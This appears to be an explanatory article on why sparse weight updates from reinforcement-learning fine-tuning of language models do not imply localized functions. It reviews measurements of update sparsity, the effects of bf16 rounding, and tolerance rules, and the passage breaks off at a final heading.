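# Why sparse parameter updates need not mean localized model functions

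## What is a sparse update, and what do people infer from it?

A sparse parameter update is a change to a neural network in which most of the network's stored numbers keep their old values. The subject drew attention in 2025, when *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues) compared publicly released language models from before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that can change a model's behaviour considerably. In most of the models, the large majority of the numbers had not changed. It takes several steps, any of which can fail, to get from this finding to the tempting conclusion that the new behaviour must be located in the numbers that changed.

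### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every possible next token. A transformer's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, so they change with the input.

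Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layers of a transformer as attached to a shared channel, the residual stream. At each token position the model keeps one long vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts out as a fixed representation of the token. Each layer then "reads" from the stream, which means that it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get its own input. It "writes" by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product back. For one common type of layer, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalization, this comes to

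$$r' = r + W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, r)$$

where $r$ is the stream before the layer, $r'$ the stream after it, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices of weights, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. Layers of this type, called MLP layers, work on one token position at a time, and the individual units to which $f$ applies are their neurons. Attention layers do a different job. They consist of several heads that run in parallel, and each head carries information from one token's position to another's. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token.

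"Part of a network" can mean several things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses "component" for a place where computation happens, such as an attention head or a neuron, and "linear feature" for a direction in the residual stream. A single head contains many weights. A direction is a pattern in the activations, so it contains no weights itself. Connecting a list of changed weights to components or features therefore takes further work.

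### Fine-tuning

Developers train a model to predict large amounts of text and then fine-tune it, that is, train it further for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply example answers and train the model to give a higher probability to each next token of those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model typically writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a second model that has learned human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that second model with an objective check. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as examples of such checks. Mukherjee and colleagues also use "RL" for some methods that learn from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, such as direct preference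 optimization (DPO).

### The definition of update sparsity

Write $\theta^0$ for the list of all weights before fine-tuning, $\theta^1$ for the list afterwards, and $n$ for the number of weights. Mukherjee and colleagues define

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. In words, update sparsity is one minus the number of changed weights divided by the number of all weights. If a model has 7 billion weights and fine-tuning changes 1.4 billion of them, the update sparsity is 80%.

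An update's measured sparsity depends on which two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) are compared, the number format, and the rule for what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues worked with models in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format, and treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than $10^{-5}$. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, consider a fixed tolerance unreliable because the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers grows with the size of the number. They in effect treat two values as equal only if their stored bits are identical. The choice of rule can change the result considerably. For the step from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, both in bf16, Wu and colleagues report 77.36% sparsity with the fixed tolerance, and Zhu and colleagues report 53.8% with their own rule.

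A sparse update does not make the resulting model sparse. In a sparse model, most weights are zero, so a computer could skip them. Suppose a matrix holds 0.50, −1.20, 0.03 and 0.80, and fine-tuning changes 0.03 to 0.05. The update is 75% sparse, but the new matrix contains no zeros, so all four weights still multiply activations whenever the model runs.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who talk about sparse updates may have any of these in mind:

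1. Few stored weights changed.
2. Training pushed on few weights.
3. The changes sit in few layers or components.
4. One identifiable part of the network performs the new function, and other parts do not.

The count of changed weights comes from comparing two stored files, so it doesn't show every weight that training acted on. During training, gradients guide the direction and size of each weight's updates. A weight can receive many updates and still end up with its old stored value, either because the updates cancel out or because they are too small for the number format to register. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In a run with PRIME, an RL algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps, Mukherjee and colleagues attributed the unchanged values of about 8% of the weights to cancellation and described roughly 70% of the weights as untouched throughout. *Understanding and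 Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that gradients were dense even though the stored updates were sparse, and attributes the difference to rounding in bf16.

A sparse update can be concentrated in one part of a model or spread throughout it. Retraining only the last layer, for example, would change a small share of the weights, all in one place. RL fine-tuning seems to spread its changes across the model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that almost all layers and matrices receive similarly sparse changes, except for layer normalization, whose weights hardly change.

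Functional localization is a separate claim, that a small part of the model does the new work. An update could change every weight slightly while one attention head did all the new work, or change only 1% of the weights and still take effect through the whole network. Anyone can compute update sparsity from the weights saved before and after the update, without running the model, so it gives no information about behaviour without further assumptions.

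### From changed weights to a located function

Suppose developers make a chat model more polite by fine-tuning it with RL that rewards courteous answers. They compare the bf16 copies of the weights from before and after, and find that 20% of the weights changed. Does this mean that politeness is located in that 20%?

Restoring the changed weights to their old values brings back the original, curt model exactly, so in one sense politeness is located in those weights. But this test would succeed for any update, even one that changed every weight, because the two models differ only in the weights that changed. The test therefore shows where the models differ, which doesn't establish where politeness is located.

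To answer politely, the model has to work out what the user wants, form grammatical sentences and choose a register that suits the occasion. It could presumably do most of this before the RL stage. If $W$ is one of the old matrices and $\Delta$ the change to it, the new model computes

$$(W + \Delta)\,x = Wx + \Delta x$$

for an incoming activation vector $x$. The term $\Delta x$ contains the whole direct effect of the change to this matrix. But $x$ is the product of all the earlier layers, and the sum passes on to later layers in which most of the weights are old. Turning up a thermostat explains why a house got warmer, though the heat still comes from the boiler.

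Someone who wants to get from "20% of the weights changed" to "that 20% performs politeness, and the other 80% does not" therefore needs a longer argument. Its premises look roughly like this, each with the question that would test it:

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| The changed weights are few, and they form a distinct part of the network. | How sparse are the updates, and where do they fall? |
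| If a stored value is the same as before, training left that weight alone. | What do low-precision arithmetic and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) contribute to the count? |
| The split into changed and unchanged weights reflects the model itself, whatever axes one uses to write down its matrices. | Would the update still look sparse in another basis, that is, with other axes? |
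| The effects of the changed weights stay within an identifiable part of the network. | How far do a few small changes spread through the activations? |
| Training changed these weights because of politeness, and a different task would have changed different ones. | Why do different tasks change many of the same weights? |

If one of these premises is false, politeness might still be local, but the count of changed weights would no longer be a reason to believe it. Researchers can also test for locality directly by intervening on a candidate part of the model and observing the effect on the behaviour. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) sensibly establishes where vision and reasoning functions lie in its models before it examines RL updates in those regions.

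### Why the inference attracts people, and who draws it

If a behaviour were confined to a known set of weights, an auditor could look for hidden unwanted behaviour in the changed weights and ignore the others. A developer could edit the behaviour, or remove it by restoring some old values, without affecting anything else. Localized behaviour would also help to explain why RL tends to damage a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does; Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that this may be because RL changes fewer weights.

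Some evidence encourages the inference from sparse updates to localized functions. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two fine-tuning runs, freezing all the weights that had not changed the first time, and obtained nearly the same models, with test scores as good or better. They also found that runs with different random seeds or different data changed many of the same weights, more than chance would predict. Elhage and colleagues found a localized function in small attention-only transformers, where particular heads, which they call induction heads, account for the models' ability to learn from earlier text in the prompt. But the freezing experiment restricted only where learning took place. The frozen weights still took part in every computation of the retrained models, so the experiment does not show how much the new behaviour depends on them.

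Model merging combines separately trained models by averaging their weights or adding up their updates, and one might expect sparse updates to interfere with each other less often. Wu and colleagues tested this directly by merging pairs of 7-billion-weight models and evaluating them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every merging method they tried improved on the average of the two SFT models, but every method made performance worse with the two RLVR models.

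Few authors draw the full inference outright. Balashov (2025) comes closest in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, asking what the changed weights represent and answering, "Perhaps they are the neurons controlling politeness, factuality, reasoning, etc." If so, Balashov suggests, one might monitor these weights for unwanted drift or design more targeted interventions. Balashov presents this as conjecture and concedes that the study did not explore in depth where in the model the changes concentrate. The preprint adds little evidence. Many of its figures match those of Mukherjee and colleagues, and it expands GRPO, the name of a common RL algorithm, as "Gated PPO" instead of Group Relative Policy Optimization.

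Wu and colleagues come close to this inference in passing, when they write that RL "focuses updates on a few key neurons to generate high-intensity activation". Their own measurements fit this poorly. About 14% to 53% of the weights differ between the RLVR models in their table and the models from which training started, all in bf16, and a few neurons would contain a much smaller share of the weights.

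Mukherjee and colleagues write that RL concentrates on a "small and consistently active subnetwork" while the other parameters remain "effectively inert". Both phrases describe training, but they are easy to misread as descriptions of the running model. A reader who does so will conclude that the new function is localized, meaning that the changed weights perform it by themselves. The paper does not claim this, and it reports that the updates are "distributed across different matrices rather than localized to specific ones".

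Zhu and colleagues also describe updates in terms of location, saying that they "consistently localize to model-preferred parameter regions". They mean the regions where visible changes occur. They call the sparsity itself a "surface artifact" and find that, for a given starting model, these regions stay largely the same across datasets and RL methods. This makes it hard to infer from the regions what the model has learned.

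## How sparse are the updates, and where in the network do they fall?

Inferring a localized function from sparse updates assumes that the changed weights are few and form a distinct part of the network. The best-known evidence that they are few is the before-and-after comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues. They compared models that developers had trained with seven different RL methods. The models ranged from 7 billion to several hundred billion weights.

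In the main comparison, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after RL, at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is perhaps the most surprising case. Its developers applied RL to a base model for more than 8,000 steps, with no SFT stage, yet 86.0% of its weights did not change. By contrast, SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged in three models.

Both ends of the RL sparsity range need some qualification. An appendix to the paper lists another RL model at 53.2%, well below the stated minimum, and the 96.0% maximum falls to 71.8% under a much stricter tolerance.

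### Later measurements

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models with their stricter rule and found that 36.3% to 91.7% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. In one of their comparisons, both methods started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on mathematics. RL left 68.3% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 18.8%.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, measured 13 pairs of models, and one of their results helps to explain why Zhu and colleagues got 53.8% for DeepScaleR and Wu and colleagues got 77.36%. The difference may come from the file format. DeepScaleR's developers released it as 32-bit numbers, and Yu and colleagues rounded both models to bf16 before comparing them. A comparison without that rounding would also count changes too small for bf16 to hold. The different rules for equality seem less likely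 to explain the gap, because Yu and colleagues also counted exact matches and also got 77.36%.

| Measurement | Rule for "unchanged" | Unchanged after RL | Unchanged after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, main comparison | within $10^{-5}$ | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | same bf16 value | 36.3–91.7% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | within $10^{-5}$ | 46.5–85.7% | 2.3–60.4% |
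| Yu and colleagues | within $10^{-5}$ | 34.7–88.0% | 3.1–29.0% |

RL updates are usually much sparser than SFT updates, but the ranges overlap. Wu and colleagues found an SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with 46.5% unchanged. So one can't tell from sparsity alone whether a model was trained with RL or SFT.

The changes after RL also tend to be small. Yu and colleagues divided the overall size of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the size of the original weights. The result was 0.07% for DeepScaleR and 0.83% for an SFT model with the same starting point. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. After RL on all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model, no weight met this threshold, so by this measure there is no changed subnetwork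 to interpret.

*PRISM* (2026) reports much denser updates from mid-training, a stage that some developers insert between initial training and fine-tuning, than from RL. Mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights in two 8-billion-weight models by at least 1%, while the RL that followed left more than 93% of the weights within 1% of their previous values.

One published measurement contradicts all of this. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that about 98% of the weights of Qwen3-14B changed under both RL and SFT. The figure is open to doubt. They report 1.44 billion changed weights, which would be 98% of a model about a tenth the size of Qwen3-14B. The average size of the change is also almost the same for their RL model and their two SFT models, although the SFT runs used a learning rate (the setting that scales each training step) 50 times higher.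 This would make sense if they compared the trained models with some model other than the one training started from, but that is a guess. Zhu and colleagues' figures of 68.3% and 18.8% appear to come from the same RL model and one of the same SFT models.

### Where the changes fall

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread evenly across layers, with layer normalization as the one exception. This held for both of the models they broke down by layer, one trained with DPO and one with PRIME. If the changes had been confined to three or four layers, a researcher would have had an obvious place to look for the new behaviour.

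Other groups have found similar results in different models. One of the models in *PRISM* combines attention and MLP layers with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention that carries information forward in a running state. By the 1% rule, RL left 93.5% of the attention weights, 94.5% of the MLP weights and 93.9% of the Mamba weights unchanged. *AuroraRL* (2026), which describes a system for training models across distant computers, reports that even a single RL step changes almost every matrix in models with 4 and 8 billion weights, but only a small fraction of the entries in each.

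Wu and colleagues found two more exceptions in the 7-billion-weight models they examined. RL made few changes to the embedding layer, which supplies the starting vector for each token, or to the output head, the final matrix that produces the next-token scores. SFT changed the output head considerably. The amount of change hardly depended on depth in the layers between these two.

The changes are less even inside a single matrix. Zhu and colleagues mapped the changed positions in five RL models with the same starting point and saw bands. In attention layers, the bands ran along rows in the query, key and value matrices, which read from the residual stream, and along columns in the output matrix, which writes the result back. These rows and columns correspond to entries in the heads' internal vectors, so RL seems to change the weights attached to some of those entries more than others. In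 a run tracked from step 240 to step 1,200, the bands appeared early and stayed in place as more weights changed.

The bands are the best sign so far that the changed weights form a distinct group, though the bands look much alike whatever the training task. The even spread of changed weights across layers rules out the simplest kind of localization, in which those weights single out a few layers as the location of the new behaviour. The layer counts don't rule out a more careful version, in which the behaviour may be located in a special set of weights spread thinly through the whole model, with a few in every matrix.

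### Sparse is not the same as low-rank

An update might also be confined to a small part of a matrix in a way that the count of changed entries would miss. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Compare two possible updates to a matrix with three rows and three columns:

$$
\Delta_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}
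\qquad
\Delta_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The first update changes only three of the nine weights, but it has rank 3, the maximum, so it alters the output for every nonzero activation vector. The second changes all nine weights but has rank 1. Its effect depends only on the sum of the incoming entries, and it changes the output along a single direction. In a more realistic case, an update that changes every diagonal entry of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, and nothing else, affects about 0.02% of the entries and still has full rank.

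LoRA saves memory by forcing each update to have a low rank. Ordinary RL doesn't seem to produce low-rank updates without that constraint. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the updates in four models and found that their average rank was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. So the changes are not confined to a small subspace of each matrix, or to a few layers.

The finding that the updates have full rank deserves less weight than it might seem to, because a large matrix with nonzero values scattered at random over a fifth of its entries will almost certainly have full rank. Full rank also doesn't distinguish RL from SFT, since Yu and colleagues found that the typical update matrix had full rank in all 13 of their pairs, including those for SFT.

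Rank also ignores size. One can write any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered from largest to smallest, and each piece adds one to the rank however tiny it is. Yu and colleagues therefore used a second measure, the stable rank:

$$
\text{stable rank}(\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2}
$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the size of the largest piece, $\sigma_2$ that of the next, and so on. It is 1 if a single piece dominates and $m$ if all $m$ pieces are equally large. The median was about 16 for DeepScaleR and about 46 for the SFT model with the same starting point. The RL update therefore acts in every direction, but more of its strength lies in a few of them.

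### Why some updates are sparser than others

KL regularization and gradient clipping, which developers use to keep RL from changing a model too much, had little effect on how sparse the updates were, although Mukherjee and colleagues first suspected them as causes. KL regularization penalizes the model for assigning answers very different probabilities than it did before, and gradient clipping limits the size of the gradient at each step. Training with GRPO left 69.8% of a model's weights unchanged with KL regularization and 68.8% without it.

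The source of the training data mattered far more. In rejection sampling, the model writes many answers and the developers use only the good ones for SFT. Training on these answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. These results suggest that the difference between SFT and RL largely reflects how familiar the training text is to the model. However, the experiments are not fully controlled, because some of the models came from different developers.

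Yu and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that RL updates are sparse because the feedback is sparse, often just one score for a whole answer. They studied on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. Across seven such models, 64% to 83% of the weights were unchanged, so updates can be sparse even when the feedback is plentiful. Yu and colleagues also trained the same starting model by SFT on answers that the same teacher had written to the same set of problems. This left 27% of the weights unchanged, compared with 83% for on-policy distillation. But the SFT run used a learning rate ten times higher and went through the data three times instead of once, so the difference can't all be attributed to the data.

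Why should familiar text lead to smaller changes? Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, derive a limit on the gradient that each weight can receive:

$$
|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\;\sqrt{F_i}
$$

Here $g_i$ is the expected gradient for weight $i$ at one training step. $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's own answers respond to a small change in that weight. The factor $a$ depends on the training method, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over answers that the model itself would write. In SFT,

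$$
a = \frac{\nu(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} - 1
$$

where $\nu$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in the training data and $\pi$ is its probability under the model.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, and rejection sampling keeps only the correct answers. Each correct answer is then 1.25 times as likely in the training data as under the model, so $a$ is 0.25 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The first square root is 0.5. If the training data instead contain one answer by a human expert, to which the model gives a probability of one in a million, the same square root is about 1,000. The formula gives only an upper limit on the gradient, so it allows a much larger gradient for unfamiliar text but doesn't guarantee one.

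The other factor, $F_i$, is small for many weights. If a small change to a weight raises the scores of all the likely next tokens by the same amount, their probabilities stay the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens often, because the plausible ways to continue a sentence have a lot in common. In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they ranked the weights by Fisher information before training. The top 1% included 47% of the weights whose gradients were in the largest 1%, whereas a random 1% of weights would have included 1% of them.

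This account explains small gradients better than it explains unchanged weights. The limit applies to a single step, and the optimizer rescales the gradients, so a weight with a small gradient can still change.

### Longer training

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that about 99% of the stored weights stay the same from one step to the next in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The changes accumulate over a run because different steps change different weights. Across 21 checkpoints from one PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues found that an average of 7% of the weights differed between neighbouring checkpoints, while the share that still matched the starting model fell steadily before levelling off near 80%.

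They suspect that most runs level off in this way, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero supports this, with 86.0% of its weights unchanged after more than 20 times as many steps. Other long runs left far fewer weights unchanged. Zhu and colleagues measured two versions of NV-ProRL, a 1.5-billion-weight model whose developers continued RL for over 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. In these versions, 38.4% and 36.3% of the weights were unchanged. Three other RL models with the same starting point, trained on mathematics or code alone, had 45.5% to 53.8% unchanged.

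The discrepancy over DeepScaleR, one of those three, is a reason for some caution about these exact levels. But Yu and colleagues found an even lower figure for JustRL, another RL model with the same starting point. Only 34.4% of its weights exactly matched the old values, and the file format can't explain this because JustRL's developers released it in bf16. The figure for an SFT model with the same starting point was similar, at 28.9%.

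Model size may explain part of the difference between these runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is hundreds of times larger. Mukherjee and colleagues noticed that larger models within a family tend to have sparser updates. In Tulu 3, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-weight version and 95.2% in the 70-billion-weight version. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison that separates the effect of size from that of training length. An auditor who inspected only the changed weights of JustRL would still have to inspect about two thirds of the model.

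## How does low-precision arithmetic hide small updates?

Computers store weights with limited precision, so a weight's stored value can stay the same even when training computes an update for it. In bf16, the format of most of the models in these comparisons, an update typically has to be at least 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight's size to change the stored value, and the update from a single RL step is usually much smaller.

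### How bf16 stores a number

A bf16 number takes up 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The exponent selects a power of two, and the mantissa selects a point between that power and the next one. Leaving aside zero and a few other special cases, the number is

$$(-1)^s \left(1 + \frac{m}{128}\right) 2^e$$

where $s$ is 0 or 1, $m$ is a whole number from 0 to 127, and $e$ is a whole number that can be negative. So there are 128 evenly spaced steps from each power of two to the next, and the spacing between neighbouring numbers is $2^{e-7}$. Between 1 and 2 the spacing is about 0.0078. Between 8 and 16 it is 0.0625, eight times as wide.

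The bf16 number nearest to 0.01 is about 0.010010, and the next one up is about 0.010071, so the spacing is about 0.000061. A computer converts a more precise number to bf16 by rounding it to the nearest number available, so every value between about 0.009979 and 0.010040 becomes 0.010010. A weight at the centre of this interval has to move by half the spacing, about 0.00003, before its stored value changes.

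RL runs often use a learning rate of around 0.000003, and the optimizer then typically moves a weight by about that amount or less at each step. The weight near 0.01 would need about ten full-sized steps in the same direction to move half the spacing between representable values. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* approximates this distance as the size of the weight divided by 256, which gives about 13 steps. Half the spacing is always between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight, so the approximation tends to overestimate the number of steps.

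The same step has very different effects on weights of different sizes:

| Size of the weight | Spacing in bf16 | Move needed from the centre | Steps of 0.000003 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000019 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.00003 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | about 80 |
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | about 1,300 |

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that most weights in language models are between 0.01 and 1 in size. It predicts from the sizes of the weights alone that rounding will hide a single step for 95% to 98% of them, even allowing for steps ten times as large as the learning rate.

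### Lost steps and accumulated steps

Whether ten hidden steps add up to a visible one depends on how the training program stores the weights. Pure bf16 training keeps only the bf16 values. When the optimizer adds 0.000003 to a weight of 0.010010, the computer rounds the result back to 0.010010. The next step starts from the same value, so a thousand such steps would leave the weight unchanged.

Mixed-precision training, which is more common for language models, avoids this loss. The optimizer updates a 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights, and the program makes a fresh bf16 copy each time it runs the model. The 32-bit format has 23 mantissa bits, so its values near 0.01 are about a billionth apart. The master weight moves from 0.010010 to 0.010013, then to 0.010016 and so on, while the bf16 copy stays at 0.010010. At the eleventh step the master weight passes 0.010040, and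 the copy jumps to 0.010071.

The copy has now moved by 0.000061, although the master weight has moved by only 0.000033 in total. So rounding can exaggerate changes as well as hide them. Near 0.01, the smallest change that can appear in a bf16 file is about 20 times as large as one training step.

Someone who compares two bf16 files can't tell why a weight's value is unchanged. Training may never have pushed the weight, its steps may all have been lost to rounding, or its master weight may have moved only part of the way to the next bf16 value when training ended. Knowing how the developers trained each model would help, but Mukherjee and colleagues note that the exact settings are not always available for the published models they compared.

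Master weights make little difference to how many bf16 values change in a single step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-weight model with 32-bit master weights, in which more than 99.4% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. Pure bf16 training gave similar results. This is expected because at any step only a few master weights are close enough to the edge of their rounding interval to cross it.

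### One step and a whole run

About 99% of weights are unchanged after a single training step. Over a whole run the share is lower, and for some models it is well under half. Rounding explains the one-step figure much better than it explains the whole-run figures, at least when master weights accumulate the small steps.

In a run of 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, a master weight would move 0.0012 if every step were equal to the learning rate and in the same direction. That is about 40 times the distance needed to change the stored value of a weight near 0.01. If steps of the same size went up or down at random, the typical net distance would be $\sqrt{400} = 20$ steps, or 0.00006, still about twice the distance needed. So if the stored value of such a weight is the same at the end, its steps were probably much smaller than the learning rate, or they cancelled out more completely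 than random steps would.

A weight near 0.1, by contrast, must move a net distance of about 80 steps before its stored value changes, so rounding could easily hide 400 steps in random directions. For larger weights, rounding can hide even steps that mostly go in the same direction.

The set of changed weights also grows slowly because many of the same weights change repeatedly. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked which positions changed in a 30-billion-weight model each time the training program sent new weights to the machines that generate answers. By the tenth transfer, about three quarters of the positions that changed in a typical matrix had changed before. They describe these positions as a persistent "hot" subspace, which might suggest a part of the network with a specialized function.

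Rounding by itself would produce some of this repetition. Small weights have narrow rounding intervals, so small updates often change their stored values. A master weight near the edge of its interval can also cross back and forth, flipping the stored value each time even though the master weight has hardly moved.

### Comparisons with 32-bit weights

Comparing the master weights with the bf16 copies from the same run shows most directly what rounding hides. Hu and colleagues did this in five RL setups with their 30-billion-weight model, including three algorithms and a setup in which the model acts as an agent. Between consecutive weight transfers, 0.60% to 0.70% of the bf16 values changed, compared with 99.4% to 99.7% of the master weights.

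For one of these runs, with GRPO, they also counted the changes in other formats:

| Format | Mantissa bits | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit master weights | 23 | 99.46% |
| fp16 (another 16-bit format) | 10 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.61% |
| fp8 (8-bit) | 2 or 3, depending on the variant | 0.07% |

About 160 master weights changed for every one whose bf16 value changed. This is strong evidence against the idea that training updates only a few weights, because every row comes from the same training run and only the number format differs.

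The 32-bit count has a weakness too, because it treats large and tiny changes alike. A weight near 0.01 counts as changed even if it moved by only a billionth. The result shows that very few weights stayed exactly the same, but not whether training moved some much further than others.

*AuroraRL* reports similar figures for other models in bf16, where a single RL step changed 1.12% of the weights in Qwen3-4B, 1.85% in Qwen2.5-72B and 2.56% in Llama3-8B. It attributes the small share of changed weights partly to rounding, and also to the low learning rates in RL and the use of training text that the model itself wrote.

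Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared training in bf16 with the same training in 32 bits. They were investigating why RL damages a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does, and considered sparse updates as one possible explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, using GRPO without KL regularization. The bf16 training produced sparse updates, while the 32-bit training produced models that performed identically without any sparsity in their updates.

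Other papers usually cite this result for the claim that sparsity vanishes in 32-bit training, but Shenfeld and colleagues report it only briefly, without giving percentages or saying which of the three tasks they repeated. Their learning rates for RL, 0.00001 to 0.00005, were also several times higher than the 0.000003 in the example above. At the upper end of that range, a single full-sized step could change a weight near 0.01 even in bf16. Their bf16 updates may therefore have been less sparse than those of a typical RL run, which makes the missing percentages a bigger problem.

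The identical performance matters more for localization than the missing sparsity, because if a model can learn the same task with a dense update, the task doesn't require a sparse one. A defender of the subnetwork view could reply that the 32-bit update might consist of the same few larger changes plus many tiny ones that have no effect. One could test this by rounding the 32-bit model to bf16, then checking how many weights still differ from the original and how well the rounded model performs. Shenfeld and colleagues don't report such a test.

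A result from Shenfeld and colleagues counts against the suggestion by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL may preserve earlier abilities because it changes fewer weights. It showed that forgetting was better predicted by how far training had shifted the probabilities of the model's answers on the new task. In experiments with a small image classifier, this shift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of the size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%.

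Zhu and colleagues tested the role of rounding by raising the learning rate, so that steps previously too small for bf16 would change the stored weights. The sparsity largely disappeared, although they give no figures. This test isolates rounding less well than comparing formats within one run, because a higher learning rate also trains a different model. It may also push training outside its normal range, since GRPO training became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005 in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. The test confirms that the number of changed weights depends heavily on the size of the steps.

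### How the rule for "unchanged" affects the count

Even when the files stay the same, the count can depend on the rule for comparing them. Zhu and colleagues treat two values $w$ and $\hat{w}$ as unchanged if

$$|\hat{w} - w| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w|, |\hat{w}|)$$

that is, if they differ by no more than 0.1% of the larger one. This works because two different bf16 numbers can never be that close. Between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ the spacing is $2^{e-7}$, and every number is smaller than $2^{e+1}$. Neighbouring numbers therefore differ by more than $2^{e-7}/2^{e+1} = 1/256$, or about 0.39%, of the larger one. For two bf16 files, the rule gives the same answer as checking whether the stored bits are identical.

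Mukherjee and colleagues used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, regardless of the weight's size. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The change is only a tenth of the tolerance, so the weight counts as unchanged, even though bf16 can represent more than a hundred numbers between the two values.

They also give an example of the opposite error. The numbers 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than the tolerance, although both round to 1024 in bf16. But bf16 can't store either number, so this error can arise only if at least one of the files uses a more precise format.

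When comparing two bf16 files, a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 detects every change to weights larger than about 0.002 in magnitude, because bf16 values in that range are more than 0.00001 apart. It can miss changes to smaller weights, which are also the ones that change most easily in bf16. The fixed tolerance can therefore overstate the sparsity but not understate it.

For the sparsest model in the main comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, the share of weights counted as unchanged drops from 96.0% to 71.8% under a stricter tolerance, so about 24% of the weights changed by less than the usual tolerance. Because both files were in bf16, all of those weights must have been smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude.

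A looser tolerance also makes the freezing experiment look more conclusive than it is. The experiment retrained only the weights that had changed the first time. Afterward, 94.0% of all the weights in the DPO model and 90.5% in the PRIME model matched those of the original run. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the match was 100%. But a weight near 0.01 can move to the next bf16 number and stay within that tolerance, so the same rule would also miss many of the changes that RL makes. The frozen weights could not differ between runs, so every mismatch was in a retrained weight. If about 20% of the weights were retrained, the share that had changed in the paper's analysis of PRIME, then the 9.5% that failed to match in the PRIME model would be nearly half of the retrained weights.

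The relative rule can also mislead if one of the files is not in bf16. It then counts any change of more than 0.1%, although rounding to bf16 would hide changes of up to 0.2–0.4% in a weight that starts at the centre of a rounding interval. This could explain the low figure that Zhu and colleagues got for DeepScaleR, which has a 32-bit file.

### Does rounding create the pattern?

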